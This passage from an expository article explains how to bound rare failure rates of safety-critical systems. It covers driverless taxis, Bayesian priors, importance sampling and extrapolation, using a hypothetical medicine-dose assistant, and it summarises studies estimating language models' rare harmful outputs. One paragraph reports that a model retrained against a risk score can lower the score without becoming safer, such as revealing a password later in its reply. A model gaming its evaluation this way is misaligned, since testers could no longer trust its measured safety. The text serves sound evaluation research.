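| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

For the five cities together, the upper bound is about a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that the taxis have had fewer serious crashes than average human drivers would have had on those streets. The bound is also below the human rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles separately. In Austin it is only just below, and one serious crash would have raised it to 0.23, above the human rate. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but the taxis haven't driven far enough there to show that they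 are better than human drivers.

Waymo compiled these figures about its own product, but they are based on crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can check. The human figures for serious crashes are not corrected for unreported crashes, which probably biases the comparison against the taxis. But Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the count of 3 could rise.

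Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths. Its serious-crash figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a separate death rate. If all 3 serious crashes had been fatal, the upper bound would be 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, well above the national figure of 1.09 deaths. Even if none had been fatal, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the required 275 million. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national figure is also a doubtful standard here because it includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo leaves out of its human comparison.

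The reduction in injuries also can't simply be applied to deaths, because the taxis' advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. An estimate for deaths would need to consider which types of crash kill people.

### Using a prior belief to shorten the test

The zero-failure rule does not account for what the assessor knew before the test. Suppose an assessor has studied a system's design and is 90% sure the system never fails. The assessor can use Bayes' theorem to work out how test results should change this *prior belief*.

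The assessor also has to decide what to assume about the other 10%. A system far above the limit would soon fail in the test and give itself away. The least favourable assumption is that the failure rate is only just above δ, where a run without failures is most likely. A system that never fails gets through *n* trials with certainty, and one just above the limit does so with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is therefore

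> 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − δ)ⁿ)

For this to be at least 95%,

> (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.474, which means *n* ≥ ln(1/0.474) / δ ≈ 0.75/δ

The ordinary rule requires about 3/δ. With the dose assistant's limit of 1 in 1,000, the test shrinks from 2,995 questions to 747. How much a prior belief saves depends heavily on its strength:

| Prior belief that the system never fails | Trials without failure needed for 95%, δ = 0.001 |
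|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose prior belief is below about 49% needs more trials than the ordinary rule requires. At 95%, the assessor needs none, because the prior belief already satisfies the requirement.

The 95% now means how strongly the assessor should believe that this particular system meets the limit, given the prior belief. It no longer refers to a share of repeated tests. The new meaning is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but the 95% is only as reliable as the 90% prior belief it depends on.

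The saving also depends on believing that the system never fails. If the assessor is instead 90% sure before testing that the failure rate is at most ε, the cautious assumption is that the rate equals ε, and the test needs about 0.75/(δ − ε) trials. For the dose assistant, an assessor who started out 90% sure that the rate was at most 1 in 2,000 would need 1,494 questions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

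Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people have such detailed beliefs, so analysts often fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve. When a test produces few failures or none, the shape of that curve can determine the answer. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior that fits them. The 747-question calculation is a simple example.

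Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied a kind of reasoning they had seen in safety assessments, to find out when it is justified. An expert who was fairly sure that a failure rate was below 1 in 100,000 would claim only that it was below 1 in 1,000, and then treat the weaker claim as certain.

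Suppose that the expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*, and says nothing more. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next demand fails could then be as high as

> *x* + *y* − *xy*

The expert's doubt counts as much as the claimed rate. Treating 1 in 1,000 as safe on this basis would require the expert to be 99.91% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

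A little testing helps a lot, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst case is then a lower failure rate, still bad but low enough that the system could have passed the test. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% sure that the rate is at most 0.0005. Before any testing, the probability that the system fails on the next demand could be as high as 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it is at most 0.00057.

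Further testing cannot bring the figure below 0.0005, because the expert has claimed nothing about lower rates. But if the expert gives even a small probability to the system having no faults, the figure can fall towards zero as successes accumulate. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a system has no faults than a belief that its failure rate is tiny. A simple program with a verified design might well be entirely correct, but it is harder to explain how one knows that a program too complex to be correct will fail only once in a million demands.

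Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to road deaths. They calculated that a developer who is 90% sure, before road testing, that its cars have a hundredth of the human death rate would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A developer who is only 10% sure beforehand would need 476 million miles.

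A death during the test greatly increases the mileage this method requires. To claim at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the developer with the 90% belief would need 3.9 billion miles, whereas a Bayesian calculation that treats every death rate as equally likely beforehand would require 1.15 billion. The higher requirement seems right, because a death is surprising if the cars are as safe as the developer believed, and so it shifts weight to the less favourable possibilities. If the assessor is sure that the system either never fails or exceeds the limit, as in the simplest calculation for the dose assistant, one failure shows that it exceeds the limit, and no later run of successes can reverse that conclusion.

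Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the worst-case prior for any number of partial beliefs and any number of observed failures. They also showed how much a convenient prior can reduce the testing required without the assessor noticing. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 demands. If one failure is observed, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

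They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the dose assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, and the assistant then answers 79 questions safely. Under the worst prior consistent with that belief, the probability that the next answer is dangerous is just under 1 in 1,000. But a different prior is the worst case for limiting the failure rate itself, and it leaves the assessor still only 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A company could report the first result and let readers assume the second, so the regulator has to specify the claim as well as the number.

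### What could justify being 90% sure

If the 90% is wrong, the shorter test gives little protection. A system whose failure rate is just above the limit has a 47% chance of passing 747 questions without a failure, compared with 5% for 2,995. Suppose assessors say "90%" about many products, but only half of them never fail and the rest are just above the limit. About a third of the products that pass the 747-question test would then be above the limit, compared with about 1 in 20 of those that pass the 2,995-question test.

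For conventional software, a strong prior belief is sometimes reasonable. For example, if a shutdown function compares a few sensor readings with fixed thresholds, engineers can write down exactly what it should do, inspect every line and prove properties of the code. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence of this kind, since it aims to remove all faults and provides little information about how often any remaining ones will cause failures.

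Even so, experts may disagree about how low a failure rate the evidence supports. Sizewell B has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one as a backup. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software originally had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence from its development, analysis and testing supported this. The assessors reviewed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the backup. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and extensive testing after the plant was licensed supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

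A track record can also support a prior belief. By the rule of succession, eight successes out of eight give a 90% chance that the next product will succeed. But someone has to verify each success, which at the dose assistant's limit takes thousands of well-judged trials per product or an equivalent record of use. This is feasible for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Yet Littlewood and Strigini complained that the software industry had collected little evidence on whether its recommended practices work, including how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

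The same track record would be useless for a limit of one in a billion, because nobody could have verified that the earlier products met it either. The reduction in testing time would also be too small to matter. A 90% belief that the system is perfect cuts the time by a factor of four, so Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies would need about 85 years instead of 342.

A 90% belief that a neural network never fails is much harder to defend, because its developers train it on examples instead of writing rules that an inspector could compare with the requirements. Zhao and colleagues see this as a reason to rely more on operational testing, and they call the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars unsolved. A language model that answers free-text questions is even less likely to be perfect, since it has no complete description of a correct answer to satisfy.

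The company could instead use the record of earlier versions. If its last eight updates all met the limit when tested, it would have some reason to expect the ninth to meet it too. But Littlewood and Strigini trust this sort of argument most when each new design changes little, and retraining a network can change its answers to any question. An update that adds a few medicines to the training data is probably similar to the last one. Switching to a new underlying model is a larger change, so the company should then repeat the full test.

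Zhao and colleagues suggest applying the prior belief to a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a simple system by conventional methods. For the dose assistant, the safety system could be a program that reads the dose in each answer, looks up the permitted maximum and blocks anything above it. An assessor could reasonably be 90% sure that this program works as intended.

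That belief can justify a shorter test of the whole assistant only if the checker covers every way an answer can be dangerous. Suppose the language model gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 200, and 30% of these answers state a permitted dose but omit an essential warning. A perfect dose checker would block the other 70%, but the assistant would still give 1.5 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions, which is above the limit.

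## Weighted sampling and extrapolation to rare failures

An assessor who can't defend a strong prior belief can still try to learn more from each trial. One way is to test more heavily on questions that are likely to go wrong, then correct the result for their overrepresentation. Another is to measure how close each answer came to being dangerous and estimate the failure rate from the near misses. Both are attractive when the limit is strict, because an ordinary test needs about 300,000 questions without a failure to support a limit of 1 potentially fatal answer in 100,000.

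### Weighting the results back to the operational profile

Suppose again that the dose assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions about children and 1 in 10,000 about adults, and that children account for 5% of questions. The failure rate *p* is then 0.000595. In *importance sampling*, the company deliberately asks too many questions about children, say 1,500 out of 3,000. It will see about 15 dangerous answers, and dividing 15 by 3,000 would give a rate more than eight times too high. Each failure therefore gets a weight:

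> *w* = share of such questions in the operational profile / share of such questions in the test

A failure on a child's dose has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and one on an adult's dose has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate is the weighted count divided by the number of trials,

> estimated *p* = (*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ) / *n*

where *f* is 1 for a trial that fails and 0 for any other.

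| | Questions in an ordinary test | Expected failures | Questions in the weighted test | Expected failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 150 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Adults | 2,850 | 0.285 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.285 |

The weighted failures match those of the ordinary test in each row, because the weight cancels the change in the number of questions. An ordinary test would need about 2.6 times as many questions to give an equally precise estimate.

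Large weights make the estimate less reliable, though. If the company devoted only 1% of the test to adults, it would ask 30 questions about them, each with a weight of 95. In about 997 tests out of 1,000, the system would fail none of these questions and the estimate would be slightly low. In the other three, a single failure would add 0.03 to the estimate, which is about 50 times the true rate. The estimate would still be right on average across many tests, but the company runs only one.

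### Finding the failures, then certifying the rate

The company in this example already knows that children's questions are risky. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) start without knowing which cases are risky in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They take a set of starting conditions for a vehicle or drone that engineers have used a simplified model to calculate as safe. They then use a more realistic simulation to bound how often a start from that set ends in failure.

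They first look for the failures with a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts whether the system will fail from an untested starting point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They mostly run the simulation at uncertain points near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and choose the remaining points at random. They then draw a simple shape around the predicted failures.

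For the test itself, they draw a share *r* of the trials from normal use and the rest from inside that shape. Under this *defensive mixture*, every starting point is at least *r* times as likely in the test as in normal use, so no weight can exceed 1/*r*.

Weighted results are no longer simple zeros and ones, so the binomial formulas don't apply. Dietrich and colleagues adapt a result called the *empirical Bernstein inequality*. With confidence 1 − α,

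> *p* ≤ *Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/α) / *n*) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3*r*(*n* − 1))

where *Z* is the weighted estimate and *V* is the sample variance of the weighted results. Good targeting makes *V* small and shrinks the middle term. The last term depends only on the number of trials, the confidence level and the largest possible weight, so targeting can't reduce it.

Their first experiment simulates a car with adaptive cruise control that has to brake behind another car. They computed the supposedly safe set for braking at 8 metres per second squared, then tested it with gentler braking at 3. They estimated the true collision rate at about 0.00845 from 100 million ordinary runs. With ten times as many trials, the weighted bound came about ten times closer to this rate, while the ordinary binomial bound came about three times closer. The weighted bound can't keep improving that fast if some trials come from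 normal use, because the weighted results then vary, so *V* stays above zero and the square-root term eventually dominates.

The second experiment simulated a four-rotor drone that must stay between two heights. The surrogate missed some of the failures, and Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the trials from the targeted region. After a million runs, at 99.9999% confidence, the weighted bound was 0.0138, slightly lower than the ordinary bound of 0.0143. The true rate was about 0.0137. The systems in both experiments failed about once in 100 runs, so neither experiment shows how the method performs on rare failures.

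*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the assurance company where one of the co-authors works, adds that the simulator has to represent the real system well enough and that the assumed distribution of normal use has to be appropriate.

### Failures outside the targeted region

If the surrogate is wrong and every failure lies outside the region it picked, only the trials from normal use can reveal one. Each trial then fails with probability *rp*, so the chance of a clean run is (1 − *rp*)ⁿ, about the same as for an ordinary test with *rn* trials. After a clean run, no method that allows for this possibility can give a 95% confidence bound much below 3/(*rn*). Targeting half the trials therefore doubles the number needed to reach a given bound.

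The bound from Dietrich and colleagues satisfies this restriction by a wide margin. When no trial fails, *Z* and *V* are zero, so the bound reduces to its last term, which is about 8.6/(*rn*) at 95% confidence. The next table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for the dose assistant's limit of 1 in 1,000.

| Share of trials from normal use | Fewest that any such method could need | Needed by the published bound |
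|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 8,609 |
| 85% | 3,523 | 10,128 |
| 50% | 5,990 | 17,216 |
| 10% | 29,956 | 86,075 |

A company that expects no failures should therefore use the ordinary test. Weighting can help a company whose product has known failures, because it measures their contribution to *p* more precisely, but it may only modestly reduce the number of questions needed. If the assistant's true rate were 0.0008 and the targeting were perfect, with 85% of trials from normal use, the published bound would typically reach 0.001 after about 57,000 questions. An ordinary test would need about 70,000 for an even chance of passing. This difference could disappear once the company counts the questions it used to find the failures. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) reduces that extra testing by using the same runs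 to train the surrogate and to decide where to sample.

Testing with far fewer questions requires an assumption about where failures can occur. If engineers could prove that the assistant never errs on adults' doses, the company could test only questions about children's doses. These make up 5% of use, so their failure rate could be as high as 0.001/0.05, or 1 in 50, and 149 questions without a failure would be enough, with almost all of the reduction due to the proof.

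### Weighted sampling of a language model's answers

A language model picks its words at random from probabilities it computes, so testers can apply importance sampling to the answers as well as the questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a less safe version of a model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

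They also showed that testing one answer per question can miss rare failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one. But the estimate applies only to the exact wording tested. For another model, Phi-4, rewording one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A regulator who wants the failure rate under a profile therefore still needs a random sample of questions.

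The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared weighted estimates with direct counts on programming tasks. On one task, the original model wrote insecure code about 1.2 times in 10,000. Two weighted estimates were 60 to 80 times too low because the amplified samples contained none of the insecure programs that the original model wrote. Their 95% intervals were narrow and excluded the true rate. On another task with the same problem, one of the weighted estimates was 11 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could see the mismatch only because they had direct counts, which an auditor wouldn't have.

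Some methods avoid building an unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes writing a small probability as a product of larger ones. If 1 answer in 10 reaches the first level of severity, 1 in 10 of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. Testers can estimate each step from a moderate sample, though they can still miss a failure that doesn't pass through the milder levels.

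### Predicting collisions from near misses

Extrapolation requires a continuous score for how close each trial came to failure. For cars, one such score is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how engineers fit a curve to the smallest values they have recorded and extend it to zero, which corresponds to a collision. The curve comes from *extreme value theory*, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest or smallest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution.

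The theory doesn't establish how many observations are enough, or whether the score measures the right thing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to validate automated driving, reports that estimated collision probabilities depend heavily on which measure of danger the engineers choose. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) fitted such a model to near misses along city roads, and the model predicted too many events at the most severe levels. The available crash records were too imprecise to check its predictions against individual crashes. A car that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry may hit one without having had any near misses with lorries first.

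### Forecasting a language model's rarest failures

For a language model, the score can be the probability that a question produces a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probabilities in a set of questions often grow predictably with the size of the set. They convert each probability *q* to a score,

> ψ = −ln(−ln *q*)

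and assume that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of questions scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

> ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer questions.

Suppose the dose company estimates *q* for 1,000 questions. The riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. From the top 1 in 100 questions to the top 1 in 1,000, *q* rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent is multiplied by two-thirds. On the assumed line, each further factor of ten multiplies it by two-thirds again. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have about a 1 in 460 chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

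Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written requests for each. Most of the forecasts were of the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. They compared the method with a simpler one that assumes the scores are normally distributed and fits the distribution to all of them. RoMA, a method for certifying neural networks, makes a similar assumption.

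| Quantity forecast | Requests tested | Requests forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Same, with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with a keyword probability above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | the whole set | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that the harmful sentence appears at least once | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

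An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Some forecasts must have been much worse, since 72% of those for the highest probability were within a factor of ten. With 1,000 test requests, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the normal distribution. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75% of their predictions about whether any request would succeed more than half the time were correct.

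These forecasts are useful warnings, but they aren't upper bounds. Jones and colleagues attach no confidence level to them and list uncertainty estimates as future work. An underestimate is worse for patients than an overestimate of the same size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring method for forecasts that lets the evaluator penalise the two errors differently.

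### Later results and the assumptions behind them

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecast on messages from real users that had been marked as toxic. They scored each message by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 messages and underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

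They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail makes it too low if scores rise faster than the line as questions get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. The worst underestimates can occur when the test contains no example of a rare, risky kind of question that users will ask.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its tail follows the line. In an artificial task where users try to extract a password, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. They warn that a model trained against a risk score can lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, and they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.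 In the replies they sampled, the retrained models never revealed the password.

Angell and colleagues also used their weighted estimates to forecast the riskiest unseen question, with good results. But they tested 30% of 7,725 questions and predicted the other 70%, so they extrapolated by little more than a factor of two. The questions were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so the unseen ones were mostly new wordings of requests they had already tested.

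Reichherzer and colleagues instead start with a model trained to avoid a failure and gradually reverse that training until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how quickly it is changing, then extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the safer model. With 1,024 judged answers per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The estimate was about 8 times too low on one task and 5 times too high on another. All the experiments used short pieces of code and a single model with 8 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities before and after training.

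Testers can check the straight-line assumption by plotting the highest scores and looking for a bend, or by refitting the line to the top 10, 20 and 50 scores and seeing whether the forecast changes. If they have 10,000 scored questions, they can also fit the line to 1,000 of them and compare the forecast with the rest. Reichherzer and colleagues compare their extrapolation with a weighted estimate from the same answers. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between them shows that at least one is wrong.

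These checks only cover the range that the testers have observed. The assistant in the earlier example is always wrong about one pair of drugs, which comes up in 1 question in 5,000. A set of 1,000 test questions has an 82% chance of missing that pair, and the scores on the other questions may still fit a line perfectly. If the mistake can be fatal, it alone makes the failure rate 20 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of asking about the pair, the company needs about 15,000 questions drawn from the profile, the same number that the zero-failure rule requires for a limit of 1 in 5,000.

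## Running the trials and detecting the failures

Three thousand safe answers support a bound of 1 in 1,000 only if the trials are independent, the testers notice every dangerous answer, and the assistant behaves in the test as it does in use. Testers can't tell from a clean run whether these conditions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood want developers to document evidence for such conditions before applying the formulas, and most of that evidence has to come from how the testers ran the trials.

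### Trials that share an outcome

Suppose the dose company writes 300 questions, words each one 10 ways and gets 3,000 safe answers. If all 10 versions of a question always share an outcome, nine of them add no information. The test then has only 300 effective trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.1%.

In practice the versions will probably agree often but not always. The *design effect* measures how much this reduces the evidence:

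> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group, and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters.

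*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured an intermediate case. Its 2,400 answers, about 20 per prompt, had a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the answers were equivalent to only about 407 independent ones. The next table applies the formula to the dose company's 3,000 safe answers.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
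|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 2,069 | 0.14% |
| 0.258 | 3.32 | 903 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.99% |

The company can't measure ρ from a run with no failures, because the outcomes don't vary. A value from another study may not apply, because ρ depends on the kind of error. If the assistant has learned a wrong dose, it will probably give that dose however the user words the question, but a misspelling may cause an error in one version only. The safe choice is to assume ρ is 1 and count only the original questions. A better plan is to draw 3,000 separate questions and ask each in one wording.

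Rewordings are only one source of groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) mentions tests with several questions about one passage, or with one question translated into many languages. For the dose assistant, a group might be several questions from one patient, or versions of one sentence with different medicine names filled in.

### How doubt about independence weakens a clean run

An assessor can rarely be certain that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated what happens when the assessor admits some doubt. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate *p* and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

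> (1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*p* / (1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *p*, the trials are independent and the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every trial has the same outcome as the one before, so the chance is 1 − *p* however long the test lasts. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the dose limit, would then pass 99.8% of the time.

Suppose that before the test, an assessor is 90% sure that the dose assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the trials are positively correlated. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the worst case is that the trials are perfectly correlated and the failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000.

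| Questions, all answered safely | Confidence that the limit holds, with no doubt about independence | With 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 2,250 | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 47% |

With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 2,250 questions and then falls. An assistant that errs once in 10,000 questions has only a 5% chance of answering 30,000 without an error, whereas a test that can't reveal failures will almost always show none. The longer the run without failures, the more likely it is that the test is faulty. Salako and Zhao mention that the cases may be unrepresentatively easy or that the oracle may miss failures. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference.

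Salako and Zhao extended the analysis in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). If the system may be free of faults, confidence reaches a limit instead of falling. With 5% doubt about correlation, an assessor who is 90% sure that the dose assistant never fails cannot exceed 94.7% confidence, instead of reaching 95% after 747 safe answers. They also found that a long test with a few isolated failures can justify more confidence than one with no failures, because the failures show that the trials aren't perfectly correlated.

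These are worst cases, and the model assumes a fixed degree of dependence, so it can't represent a software update halfway through the test. But they show that after a few thousand clean trials, checking the test may be more useful than extending it. For example, testers can plant known dangerous answers among the real ones and see whether the oracle detects them.

### State that carries over between trials

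If a program keeps data in memory between trials, earlier trials can affect later ones. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that adds 1 to a counter on every run and fails after 65,535 runs because the counter can't hold a larger number. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run without a failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Those 35,040 hours would be enough for an upper bound of about 1 failure in 11,700 hours.

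Daniels and Tudor conclude that a constant failure rate is an unwarranted assumption for most software. Their examples justify checking the assumption, but it can still be reasonable for a system that restarts before every demand, in testing and in use. Ladkin and Littlewood cite some reactor protection systems, which return to the same initial state each time. Testers have to verify that the restart is complete. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the leftover contents to generate random numbers.

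The dose assistant might remember earlier questions. For example, a parent might ask about their own back pain, then about "a fever" without mentioning that the patient is now their child, and get an adult dose. Testers who open a new chat for every question won't see this mistake. If they ask all 3,000 questions in one chat, an early misunderstanding may affect hundreds of later answers. Each trial should therefore be a whole conversation, or a user's whole history if the assistant remembers earlier conversations. The bound then applies to the failure rate per conversation or per user, instead of per question.

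Some systems take too long to restart before every trial. For these, Littlewood and Strigini suggest sampling trials that are far apart in a long run. For example, two calls made hours apart will hardly affect each other at a telephone exchange. When one fault produces a burst of failures, testers can count the burst as one event, provided the failure rate they claim is a rate of bursts. To check whether earlier trials affect later ones, they can ask the same questions early and late in long sessions and compare the failure rates.

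The surroundings can also affect every trial at once. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The dose assistant may depend on an online medicine database that was available throughout the test. Changing the software has the same effect. Daniels and Tudor say that any change restarts the test unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results, so testers should record the model version with every answer.

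### When the oracle misses failures

Littlewood and Strigini define an oracle's *coverage* as the probability that it rejects a trial that has failed. If a pharmacist marks the dose assistant's answers and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, the test measures 0.8*p* instead of *p*. The upper bound therefore has to be divided by 0.8, and a clean run of 2,995 questions supports a bound of only 0.125%. With coverage *O*, the number of trials without failure becomes

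> *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *O*δ)

or 3,744 questions for the dose assistant.

The coverage is also uncertain. Suppose the company plants 50 dangerous answers and the pharmacist catches 40. The true coverage could plausibly be as low as 66%, the lower bound at 97.5% confidence. If the company also uses 97.5% confidence for the failure rate, so that it has 95% confidence in both claims together, it needs about 5,560 questions. That is enough only if the planted answers are as hard to spot as real ones, rather than all being obvious overdoses.

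*False alarms* are safe answers that the oracle marks as dangerous. If it marks 1% of safe answers this way, 3,000 questions produce about 30 false alarms, and even a perfect assistant has practically no chance of passing a zero-failure test. The simplest remedy is for a second pharmacist to review every flagged answer. At five minutes each, 30 reviews take two and a half hours, compared with 250 hours for marking all 3,000 answers. The company shouldn't choose the reviewer, because each overturned verdict helps it pass.

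This division of work suits AI graders, which are cheap but make mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. The grader passed only about 3% of the answers that the humans judged incorrect, but it rejected 15% of those they judged correct. At these rates, a test of 3,000 dose questions would produce about 450 false alarms, though the rates may differ for doses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a grader's error rates can depend on what it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one system to another. The company should measure them again for each new version of the assistant.

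*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that scores from an imperfect grader are generally biased unless someone corrects them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a correction for certification. They use a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate the grader's coverage *O* and its false-alarm rate *f*. A system exactly at the limit should then have a share of its answers flagged equal to

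> *f* + (*O* − *f*)δ

and the system passes if the observed share is far enough below this, allowing for chance in all the estimates.

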